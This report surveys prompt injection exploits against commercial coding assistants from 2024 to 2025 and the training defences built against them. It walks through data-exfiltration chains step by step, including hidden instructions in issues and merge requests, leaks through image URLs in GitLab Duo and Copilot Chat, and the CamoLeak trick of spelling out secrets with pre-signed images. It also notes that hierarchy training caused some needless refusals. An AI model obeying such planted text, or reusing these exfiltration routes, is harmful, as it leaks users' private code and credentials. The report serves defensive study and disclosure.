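# Documented prompt injection exploits against commercial coding assistants, 2024–2025

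## What is prompt injection, and how does it reach a coding assistant?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. An outsider puts text into something the model will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a website's form and the site runs them as part of its own command.

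Coding assistants are commercial products in which a language model reads and edits code. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide their history into code completion (2020 to 2022), chat (2022 to 2024) and, since 2024, agents that read files, run shell commands and browse the web. The move to agents matters most for security because an agent can take actions itself, while an assistant that completes a line can at worst suggest bad code for a programmer to accept or reject. During 2024 and 2025, researchers showed repeatedly that planted text could make these products leak private data or run commands, and in one case an intruder planted the text in a product's own files.

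### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks GitHub's Copilot assistant, running in agent mode in Microsoft's code editor VS Code, to summarise an issue. An issue is a post on a software project's page that reports a bug or proposes a change, and on a public project almost anyone with an account can write one. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a security post from August 2025, describes what happens next.

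Along with the question, the editor sends the model relevant files from the open project, information about the user and the files in use, and a definition of every available tool. All the text the model receives for its next step is called the context. The model can only produce text, so it outputs a tool call, which is a request for the editor to fetch the issue. The editor runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation history and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of requesting another tool.

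An attacker needs to control only text that a tool returns. Once the tool has run, that text sits in the model's context beside the programmer's question and stays there for the rounds that follow. The model would summarise an ordinary bug report, but if the report contains an instruction to read a file and send its contents elsewhere, the model may make those tool calls instead. Nothing in the calls shows that they came from the report rather than the programmer.

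VS Code's request to the server separates instructions from tool results by labeling each message with a role: "system" for the product's standing instructions, "user" for the programmer, "assistant" for the model's earlier output, and "tool" for results. But the server then combines the messages into a single text prompt. GitHub's tester found that tool output could lead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to do something entirely different from what the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most thoroughly trained to resist, but the attack still worked on it reliably. These are one tester's observations and do not include success rates.

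When the messages merge, the labels remain in the text as markers, and developers train models to give some sources priority over others, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found a way to measure how much the markers actually count inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the content was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker.

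They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. The classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, and 83% when there were none. The reasoning still scored 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, so its style outweighed the label. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so extending the result to the closed models inside most commercial assistants is an inference, though a plausible one.

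In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also traces many security flaws in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and likewise compares the problem to SQL injection. Database programmers can fix SQL injection with queries that keep the command separate from the user's data. That fix doesn't carry over to prompts, which, as GitHub points out, follow no such schema.

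### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the primary user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a resource the model will read, and the primary user is often the victim. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around restrictions on a model's output, for instance to obtain text the model would normally refuse to write.

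Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. The software-security foundation OWASP treats it as one form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. Willison wants the two kept apart, and has argued since March 2024 that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. He says developers who confuse the terms tend to dismiss the problem, because they see a chatbot reciting something embarrassing as its vendor's concern rather than their own. His distinction is more useful for coding assistants, since a programmer who asks for a summary of an issue is not trying to bypass any restrictions. From here on, "prompt injection" without a qualifier means the indirect form.

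Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024, Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of his own tools. When somebody asked it about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil, because its search step had retrieved old release notes that contained a sample prompt asking for that character.

### Where outside text gets in

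GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, documentation from one of GitHub's main competitors, lists file contents, issues, comments, merge request descriptions, outside data sources and the output of tools. Maloyan and Namiot add several more. For a coding assistant the main entry points are these:

- Source code, including comments, README files and the manifests that name a project's dependencies. A programmer who has just downloaded a stranger's project has downloaded the stranger's text too.
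- Issues, and the comments under them.
- Pull requests (GitLab calls them merge requests), which are proposals to change a project's code. An assistant that reviews one has to read it.
- Chat messages, where the user has connected the assistant to a service such as Slack.
- Web pages that the assistant fetches while looking something up.
- Rule files, which the assistant loads from the project as standing instructions.

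Most of these routes require very little of an attacker. The weakest adversary in Maloyan and Namiot's threat model can post issues, pull requests and code comments, or publish a web page, and has no access to anything private. According to Willison's page of posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the web route in 2025 by planting instructions in tiny type on a page disguised as an integration guide. Google's Antigravity editor read the page, and its Gemini model then gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out through a browser.

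Rule files differ from the other items on the list because they exist to give the assistant instructions. A model should arguably treat the text of an issue as information, but it would be malfunctioning if it ignored a rule file.

### Tools, permissions and MCP

The effect of an injected instruction depends on which tools the model can use and who must approve their use. In VS Code, a tool can show the user a confirmation message before it runs. GitHub calls this the primary defence against prompt injection, and sensitive tools, such as the one that installs extensions, always require confirmation. Reading a file does not, because confirming every small step would be tedious. Some assistants also have an auto-approve setting that lets tool calls run without confirmation.

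Confirmation dialogs can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. People who see too many of them stop reading and click yes, which Willison calls "prompt fatigue". The software that decides when to ask can also have bugs. GitHub's tester found several ways to get Copilot to perform a malicious action without any confirmation, and the VS Code team has since addressed them.

Coding assistants now get many of their tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting a model to outside services such as GitHub or Slack. A program called an MCP server connects the assistant to the service. Maloyan and Namiot list three things a server can offer: resources (data to read), prompts (reusable instruction templates) and tools (functions that the model can ask to run). In the example above, GitHub's MCP server fetched the issue. The server's tool descriptions also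 enter the context, so whoever writes the server can include text that the model will read.

Willison says the weakness exists any time a model has tools and may encounter untrusted input, so MCP did not create it. But the protocol makes risky combinations easy to assemble, because users pick servers from different sources and no single vendor oversees the result. The March 2025 version of the specification says a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" is weaker than "must", and Willison advises developers to read it as "must".

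Instead of asking the user to approve actions, a vendor can confine the assistant. GitLab uses one approach or the other depending on where the agent runs, according to its 2026 documentation, which describes the product after the main disclosures. Automated jobs on GitLab's runners work inside an isolated virtual machine with restricted network access, and no human approves their steps. Agents in a programmer's own editor have no sandbox, and the programmer approves terminal commands and any call that writes to GitLab.

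### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison, an assistant is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he named the lethal trifecta. In the running example, the private data might be a password file on the programmer's machine or the code of a private project, and the untrusted content is the issue. The exfiltration route is whatever can carry the data to a place the attacker can read. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless. For example, stolen text can travel inside a web address that a tool requests, the address of an image that loads or a link that the user clicks.

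An attacker can use the same channel to deliver malicious instructions and collect stolen data. GitLab describes a possible attack in which a merge request on a public project contains hidden instructions, and a developer asks an agent in the editor to review it. The agent then reads a private login key from the developer's machine and posts it as a review comment, where the attacker can read it. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* observes that a single connection can supply everything such an attack needs, citing a case in which researchers used a public issue to extract details of private projects.

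The test is useful in practice because removing any one of the three elements stops the theft, even if the model still follows the injected text. Willison lists well over a dozen affected products, including GitHub Copilot Chat (June 2024) and GitLab's Duo chatbot (2025), and says that almost all the vendors fixed the problem promptly, usually by closing the route through which data had left. This kind of fix can leave the model as susceptible to injected instructions as before.

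An injected instruction can also do damage without sending data out, for example by deleting files or running a program on the victim's machine. GitLab's version of the trifecta covers such cases by replacing outside communication with "autonomous action without approval" and counting the power to modify systems alongside access to private data. GitLab judges that its sandboxed jobs do not combine all three elements under this wider definition. In the editor and in web chat, unless someone strictly limits the tools, all three are present and security depends mainly on human approval.

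### CVE numbers, CVSS scores and what counts as a case

Public accounts of these flaws often cite a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers. For example, CVE-2025-53773 identifies a flaw that allowed injected text to switch on Copilot's auto-approve setting. Readers can use the number to match a researcher's account to a vendor's patch. Its assignment means that an authorised organisation recognised the flaw, but is not evidence that anyone exploited it. A product without a CVE number may still have had flaws, because a vendor can often fix them on its own servers without issuing one.

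Counting CVEs is also error-prone. In their introduction, Maloyan and Namiot refer to more than 30 CVEs affecting coding assistants, but later, citing the same research, they refer to more than 30 vulnerabilities. These counts can differ because a vulnerability may have no CVE number.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The base score, which most notices quote, combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to do something, and how a successful attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. It does not estimate how likely an attack is. It also fits prompt injection rather badly. Whether a model obeys planted text one time in ten or nine times in ten matters a good deal in practice, but the base score reflects this only through a coarse rating of complexity.

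In this report, a documented case must involve a named commercial product, a public account from 2024 or 2025, and a demonstrated effect, meaning that data was leaked, a command ran, or a protected setting changed, even if only on the tester's own machine. GitLab's example of the stolen login key is hypothetical, so it doesn't qualify. The 1,000 leak attempts that Ye and colleagues ran don't qualify either, because they targeted an experimental agent rather than a commercial product.

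The cases that qualify differ widely in their consequences. Most are proofs of concept, in which researchers attacked their own accounts or machines, as GitHub's tester did. Cases in which malicious text ships to users inside a product or an update are more serious, though shipping alone does not show that the text did anything on their machines. Harm counts as confirmed only if someone other than the tester lost data, money or working systems, and the victim, the vendor or an investigator has said so. A lack of reported victims is weak evidence that there were none, because victims may not notice an attack. GitHub says that in one of its own demonstrations, a user who asked about the issue might never realise that an access token had gone to an outside server.

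## How are models trained to ignore injected instructions?

Role labels help only if the model has learned to treat text differently according to its label. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to teach this. They argued that prompt injection, jailbreaks and attempts to extract a product's hidden instructions all work because models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Real operating systems give ordinary programs fewer rights than the core of the system, and the researchers wanted models to rank instructions similarly.

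### Ranking the sources

One ranking used in training gives the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool output. When an assistant fetches a GitHub issue, the issue is tool output, so any instruction in it has the lowest priority.

A model should still follow some lower-ranked instructions. Wallace and colleagues divide lower-ranked instructions into aligned ones, which have the same goals as the instructions above them, and misaligned ones. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to reply in Spanish, it should do so. Even a web page can contain an aligned instruction, such as "click here" next to the basketball score the user asked for.

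A misaligned instruction may oppose a higher-ranked one, as when a customer tells a car dealer's bot to sell a car for a dollar, or it may be unrelated, as when the customer asks the bot to explain an equation from fluid dynamics. In both cases the model should ignore the instruction if it can, and refuse only if there is no other way to proceed. Counting unrelated instructions as misaligned is important for coding assistants, because an injected request to read a file usually adds to what the programmer asked for rather than contradicting it.

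### Making the training examples

The researchers generated their examples automatically. For aligned instructions, they used a method called context synthesis. They had a language model write a request with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it into separate instructions ("write a poem", "use Spanish", "use 20 lines"). They then placed these instructions at different ranks and trained the model to give the same answer it would give if the whole request were in the system message.

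For misaligned instructions they used the opposite method, context ignorance. The target is the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For injections in web pages, the procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers took existing examples in which a model searches the web and answers a question correctly.
2. An attacker model wrote instructions to insert into the search results. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its text threw the original model off course.
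3. They trained the defended model to produce the original answer even though the inserted text was now in its context.

For tasks like summarising and translating, the researchers used a variation on this method. They had a model do the task with an extra system message warning it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to find and discard examples where the injection still worked. Then they trained the model on the remaining answers without the warning, so that it would behave as if the warning were always there.

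The researchers applied this approach to GPT-3.5 Turbo, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate target answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it is rewarded for the kind of answer people prefer. The only reward they specify is the attacker's. The defended model learns the hierarchy from the target answers, so a correct answer to an injection is in effect one that the injection hasn't changed.

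Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could avoid injections by never following lower-ranked instructions, but that this would badly damage its ability to follow instructions at all. They still accepted this tradeoff for web pages and tool output. Their training data treats every instruction found there as misaligned, which they list as something to refine later. This does little harm to a chatbot that looks up sports results, but a coding assistant regularly works with files that contain instructions its user wants followed.

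### Results on GPT-3.5 Turbo

The comparison model was fine-tuned on the same general data but without the hierarchy examples. The model trained on hierarchy examples was more robust on all the main tests, by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. The researchers also left some kinds of attack out of the training data: jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password from the system message, and injections through tools other than web browsing. Robustness to these rose by up to 34%.

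The gain on unfamiliar tools shows that the training carries over to another tool, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can resist a different kind of attacker. The injections in the test were new, but they came from the same attacker model that had written the training examples. The jailbreak result is better evidence of resistance to other attackers, since the researchers took those prompts from a public collection and from attacks known to have worked on ChatGPT.

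Hierarchy training caused some needless refusals. On most tests the trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as often as the comparison model, but it refused more often when asked harmless questions about its system message or given harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The researchers had designed both tests to target likely failures of hierarchy training, so they didn't expect a noticeable effect in ordinary use. The two models scored similarly on general benchmarks. Explaining the ranking in the system message of a model without this training worked far less well than training.

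GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. The ranking has lasted, though OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system message, which it now reserves for itself, and the user. Real agents may need many more levels. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), a paper on hierarchy training for models that also read images, reports that one recent benchmark for agents uses up to 12.

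### Marking text inside the model

This kind of training needs a signal that shows where each piece of text came from. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) compares three places to put the signal.

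The simplest way to separate instructions from data is to mark the start of each with its own special token, as defences such as StruQ and SecAlign do. SecAlign also uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A second approach, instructional segment embedding, adds a learned vector to every token's embedding, so each token carries its own mark and the model doesn't have to keep track of the boundary.

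Both methods supply the mark only once, at the input. Kariyappa and Suh, who work at the chip maker NVIDIA, suspected that it loses force as the text passes through the layers. Their method, Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR), adds it again at every layer:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sⱼ[kᵢ]

Here xᵢⱼ is the model's internal representation of token *i* as it enters layer *j*, kᵢ is the token's privilege level, and sⱼ[kᵢ] is a set of numbers learned for that level at layer *j*. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and three privilege levels, these numbers add about 0.4 million parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

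The researchers tested AIR with gradient-based attacks, in which an attacker with access to the model's internals calculates which tokens would make the desired output more likely. Attack success rates were between 1.6 and 9.2 times lower than with the earlier methods, with no significant loss in the quality of ordinary answers. That is a large improvement, but the test conditions were very different from those of a coding assistant. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and on one of the two datasets the injected instruction was always to print the same word. System and user instructions also shared one privilege level, so the experiment tested the separation of instructions from data and not the full ranking.

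AIR's premise fits a later finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that the style of a passage can outweigh its role marker inside a model. They didn't test AIR, so we can only guess whether it would fix that problem. Only a company that controls the model's architecture can add marks of this sort, so vendors that build their assistants on someone else's model can't.

### Reinforcement learning on conflicts

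OpenAI returned to the subject in March 2026 with a training dataset, this time explicitly rewarding the defended model for respecting the ranking. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), describes three problems with the obvious way of doing this. A model can fail because the task is too hard, and the grader would then give it a low score for a reason unrelated to the ranking. If the grader is itself a language model, it can misjudge subtle conflicts. A model can also earn a lot of reward by refusing everything.

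*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses easy tasks that a program can grade. Each task has a simple high-ranked instruction, such as to reply in a particular data format or never to reveal a PIN, and a short Python program that checks whether the reply complies. An attacker model writes the lower-ranked message. It tests each draft on the current version of the defended model, receives the program's grade, and can revise the draft until it runs out of attempts. The defended model is rewarded if its reply to the final message satisfies the high-ranked instruction. As the defended model improves, the attacker has to find better attacks.

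To discourage blanket refusal, some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden. For example, the system message might include a password marked as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to repeat the password. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

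The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on the full dataset and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but the score for conflicts between the system's and the developer's instructions stayed at 0.86. The model also became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, with its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model falling from 0.71 to 0.66 and a score meant to reflect users' preferences falling from 0.46 to 0.40.

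The evidence on prompt injection is mixed. The score on OpenAI's internal benchmark rose from 0.44 to 1.00, but the score on CyberSecEval 2, a published benchmark, rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The internal benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, so a perfect score means the model resists those attacks and perhaps others like them. For a harder test, the researchers paid 127 people, who could keep trying, to attack the models on tasks from the dataset, with a bounty for success. The attackers broke GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against it. With a second model checking the replies, the figure was 7.1%.

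The researchers also trained an attacker model specifically against GPT-5-Mini-R, and its success rate kept climbing as it learned. The same kind of checking slowed it down considerably, although on fixed tests it had done little for the trained model. OpenAI describes GPT-5-Mini-R as an internal model, so none of these are figures for an assistant on sale. (Success rates on commercial models come later in the report.)

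### OpenAI's written rule on tool output

Developers also have to decide how a model should treat instructions in tool output. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks a set of fixed rules first, followed by instructions from the system, the developer and the user, in that order. Tool output, file attachments, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

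A higher-ranked source can delegate authority to lower-ranked text, explicitly or implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature. The assistant should then follow instructions in the project's README, its AGENTS rule files, and relevant code comments. It should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the assistant should ask the user. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and tell the user plainly what it assumed.

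The model should also consider where the text came from and how much the user is likely to know about it. It should trust a rule file in the current project more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and it should not trust a random web page at all. Even when a user explicitly tells the model to follow outside instructions, it should not always do so. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should stop and check with the user.

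This rule makes more sense for programming than the 2024 training assumption that every instruction in tool output is misaligned, but it is much harder to train a model to follow it. Guo and colleagues left out tasks that a program can't grade objectively, and a program usually can't objectively grade whether a user meant to give authority to a particular paragraph.

The *Model Spec* is a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't fully meet it. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. The changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern topics such as conversations with teenagers and questions based on false premises. None is about tool output, although the update included some small changes that the notes don't describe.

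### One issue, two requests

Suppose someone files an issue on a public project, reporting that a program misreads dates. Near the end, they ask any AI assistant handling the issue to open the project's private settings file and include its contents in the reply. A programmer then asks an assistant to summarise the issue.

The model's context now holds a system message from the vendor, the programmer's request and the issue, which arrived as tool output. The model should summarise the bug report and leave the settings file alone. It may mention the odd request in the issue, since that is information about the issue. Under context ignorance, the model would be trained to produce the summary it would have written without the injected sentence.

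It is tempting to think that a low rank is enough to produce this result, but it isn't. Guo and colleagues define their ranking as a procedure. Start with every possible response and go down the ranks, at each level keeping only the responses that satisfy the instructions there. If an instruction would leave no responses at all, discard it. In symbols, with Bᵢ for the responses still allowed after level *i* and Cᵢ for those that satisfy the instructions at that level:

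Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

An assistant can summarise an issue, as the programmer asked, and also open a file, as the injected text asked. Because some responses satisfy both instructions, the procedure keeps the injected one unless we read the programmer's request as forbidding everything else. The dataset's graders could also miss an injection that adds a second task and leaves the main one intact, because they check whether the reply satisfies the high-ranked instruction. The 2024 idea that unrelated instructions are misaligned would rule out opening the file, as would OpenAI's rule that tool output has no authority unless someone delegates it.

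Now let the programmer say "fix what the issue asks for" instead. The text of the issue has become the task, and an assistant that ignored every instruction in it would be useless. Applying OpenAI's rule to various things the issue might contain gives roughly this:

| The issue asks the assistant to | "Summarise this issue" | "Fix what the issue asks for" |
|---|---|---|
| correct the way the program reads dates | report the request | do it |
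| check the date format in the settings file | report the request | open the file, if the fix depends on it |
| install an unfamiliar package | report the request | ask the programmer first |
| copy the settings file into a public comment | report the request, don't do it | don't do it, and tell the programmer |

The role label no longer helps in the right-hand column. All four requests come from the same author, arrive through the same tool and have the same rank, so the model has to work out which ones the programmer would want. An attacker who knows this will try to make the harmful request look like an ordinary part of the repair. Reading the settings file, for example, could be a necessary step in fixing the bug or the first step in a theft.

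In a March 2026 post on ChatGPT's defences, OpenAI treats prompt injection partly as social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving up access. It combines this view with an older technique, source-sink analysis. Like the lethal trifecta, this technique looks for a dangerous combination, in this case a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In the example, the issue is the source and the public comment is the sink.

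### Three questions to ask of every case

The exploits in the following sections differ in their details, but we can ask the same things about each of them.

1. **Did the model obey text it should have ranked lower?** If the programmer asked for a summary and the model opened the settings file, it did. If the instruction came from a rule file, the answer is less clear, because the assistant is supposed to follow those.
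2. **Would correct ranking have prevented the harm?** It would have in the case of the summary. When the programmer has asked the assistant to carry out the issue, a model can rank every source correctly and still be fooled by a harmful step that looks like part of the job.
3. **Which external control failed?** An external control is a limit that software outside the model enforces, such as a permission, a sandbox or a confirmation dialog. If the settings file ended up in a public comment, the assistant's software let the model read the file and then let it post the contents. Either it never asked the programmer for approval, or it asked and the programmer clicked yes.

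## How did assistants leak private code through images in their replies?

In three cases from 2024 and 2025, displaying an assistant's reply was enough to leak data, because the reply contained an image and the user's software fetched it. Leaking data this way doesn't require a tool for posting comments or sending messages.

### How an image carries data out

Chat assistants usually write their replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Asterisks around a word make it bold, for example, and other notation inserts an image by giving its web address. The chat window converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and displays the result. To show an image, the window requests the file from the server named in the address as soon as the reply appears, without asking the user.

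A web address can carry data for the server as well as the name of a file. If an injected instruction gets the model to put a password in an image's address, the request for the image sends the password to whoever runs the server. Any picture will work, including one too small to see.

Loading the image completes the lethal trifecta by providing a way to send private data out. This is easy to overlook because the model only writes text, and the leak happens when other software displays it. No tool call sends the data, so a confirmation dialog for such calls would never appear. A link in the reply can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it.

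### Copilot Chat in VS Code

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat on 25 February 2024 and published it that June in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Copilot Chat was a VS Code extension that let programmers ask questions about their code. It sent the code and the question to GPT-4, then rendered the Markdown reply, including images.

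Rehberger put an instruction in a comment in a source file and had Copilot analyse the file. The model followed the instruction and added details from earlier in the conversation to the address of an image on his server. When the extension requested the image, it sent those details to the server.

He demonstrated a leak of chat history, which is narrower than a leak of a whole private project. The model didn't have to retrieve anything beyond what was already in its context. Still, programmers paste code, error messages and sometimes passwords into these chats, so the history can be sensitive.

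GitHub replied on 6 March that the report was valid and that it was already tracking the problem internally. It confirmed a fix on 12 June, after Rehberger asked about it. Rehberger wrote that Copilot Chat no longer seemed to render images at all, but Willison wrote, in a note also called *GitHub Copilot Chat*, that GitHub disabled images from untrusted domains. Either change would have stopped the demonstration, because the image was on Rehberger's server.

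The technique was already known. Rehberger says his series of similar findings began with Bing Chat, and Willison lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier examples. Rehberger thinks no defence against the injection itself works every time. He advised GitHub not to render links or images, or to allow only listed domains if it had to render them. He also wanted GitHub to warn users that they couldn't trust Copilot's output when Copilot had read a stranger's code.

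### GitLab Duo

GitLab received a report about its assistant, Duo Chat, less than three weeks after Rehberger contacted GitHub. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) described how a comment on a public issue could make Duo read a private issue in another project and put its contents into a link. The attacker had no access to that project, but the victim did. The victim had to ask Duo two questions and then click the link, and the injections worked about one time in three. joaxcar therefore rated the attack's complexity as high.

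The report divided this into two problems. First, Duo read other people's comments as part of its prompt, which joaxcar thought was probably hard to fix. Second, Duo would produce links to any website, for which the report suggested three simple fixes: stop rendering links whose label hides the address, allow only listed domains, or warn users before they leave GitLab.

In February 2025 Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, reported an attack on GitLab Duo that didn't require the user to click anything. The firm's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May, explains how he combined several weaknesses.

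He began by testing where he could plant an instruction. Duo, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, followed text in merge request descriptions, commit messages (the short notes that accompany changes to code), issues, comments and source code. He also found ways to hide the text from people, using GitLab's notation for mathematical formulas to make it white on a white page, as well as invisible characters and encoded text. A model reads the characters in a document rather than the page a browser displays, so it could read white text that a careful programmer would not see when checking the page.

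The next weakness was in how GitLab displayed Duo's replies. The software converted each piece of a reply to HTML and displayed it as the model produced it, before the structure of the whole reply was available. But whether an HTML tag should be active depends on the surrounding text. A tag inside a code sample, for example, should appear as plain characters, but GitLab's piece-by-piece rendering could make it a working part of the page.

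GitLab passed replies through DOMPurify, a widely used library that strips dangerous HTML. It blocks most attempts to run an attacker's code in a page but allows images, forms and links by default. Those defaults make sense for an ordinary web page, where a picture from another site is harmless, but are less suitable for a model's reply when the model has just processed both a stranger's text and the user's private files.

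Duo also worked with the permissions of whoever was using it, and could look up a merge request that the user didn't have open. Mayraz put these pieces together as follows:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in the source code of a merge request on a public project.
2. The victim asks Duo an ordinary question about the file.
3. Duo reads a merge request in a private project that the victim can see, encodes the code changes and puts them in the address of an image.
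4. The victim's browser requests the image, and the attacker's server receives the code.

In the test, changes to a private iOS project reached Mayraz's server. The planted instruction must point to a specific merge request, so a real attacker would need to know or guess its address. Mayraz describes the address format as straightforward, but the name of a private project may be harder to guess. He also suggests that an attacker could steal confidential issues the same way, including reports of security flaws that GitLab had not yet fixed, but he does not claim to have done this.

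GitLab's patch stopped Duo from rendering images, forms and similar elements that point to domains outside gitlab.com. Willison describes the rule as covering links too. GitLab's code history shows that developers later refined a list of trusted link domains. The list includes the company's documentation site and has a setting for customers who run GitLab on their own servers. The approach resembles one of three that joaxcar suggested the year before.

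### Did GitLab also fix the prompt injection?

According to Legit Security's post, GitLab acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and confirmed that it had fixed both the injection and the HTML flaw. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft*, which draws on Dark Reading's reporting, partly contradicts this. It says GitLab fixed the rendering but told Legit that it didn't consider the injection a security issue, because injection doesn't directly give anyone unauthorised access or run code.

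GitLab may have changed its position between the two accounts, or it may have meant only that the injection could no longer lead to the reported theft. In the second case, the one patch Legit describes would be enough to make the exploit chain "no longer possible", as Legit states. Showing that GitLab had also fixed the injection would require planting the same hidden text after the patch and finding that Duo ignored it. Neither account reports such a test.

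GitLab's documentation on Duo's guardrails describes some defences against the injection itself. GitLab puts tags around code and logs and tells the model to focus on the tagged content. Its newer agent platform also checks for injection attempts and logs or blocks them. These measures may well lower the success rate, but the tags are only text in the context, so the model can still ignore them. GitLab says the guardrails do not eliminate all vulnerabilities.

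SecurityBuzz's *GitLab's AI Vulnerability Highlights the Dark Side of Prompt Injection* reports that GitLab later patched another flaw in Duo involving prompt injection, CVE-2025-6945, in version 18.5.2 and in updates to two older versions. This makes it hard to believe that GitLab had solved prompt injection in Duo by May 2025, though it doesn't mean that Mayraz's attack had started working again. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that GitLab closed the reported leak.

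### CamoLeak

In June 2025 Mayraz found a related flaw in the version of Copilot Chat built into GitHub's website. GitHub had fixed it by 14 August, and Legit Security's *CamoLeak* made it public on 8 October.

GitHub officially supports comments that are in a page's Markdown but don't appear on the page, so Mayraz didn't need white text this time. He hid an instruction in a comment in a pull request's description. The project's owner got the usual notification, which didn't show the instruction. When Mayraz logged in as a different user and asked Copilot to explain the pull request, it followed the instruction. Like Duo, Copilot had the same access as the person asking, so the instruction could direct it to that person's private projects.

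In an early version of the attack, Copilot encoded the contents of a private project in a link, which the victim then had to click. Using an image would avoid the need for a click, but GitHub already had two defences against leaks through images.

The first is a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser to say where a page may load material from. GitHub's policy blocks images from domains it doesn't own. The second defence exists because people want to put pictures from other websites in their README files. GitHub fetches those pictures for them through a proxy called Camo. When someone submits Markdown containing an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with one on Camo that includes a cryptographic signature:

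s = HMAC(K, u)

Here u is the original address, K is a secret key that only GitHub holds, and HMAC is a standard function that computes a signature, s, from the two. Camo fetches the image only if the signature matches. A model can't compute s without the key, so if it writes a new address with a password in it, the signature will be missing or wrong and Camo will refuse the request.

The signature shows only that GitHub processed the address at some point, not that the image is safe to display in a particular reply. Anyone can get GitHub to process an address by submitting some Markdown. Mayraz obtained signed addresses in advance for a set of images on his own server, one for each letter and symbol he might need, and included them in the hidden instruction. Copilot could then spell out a secret by choosing images from the set. None of the addresses contained the secret, but the order in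 which the requests reached the server revealed it.

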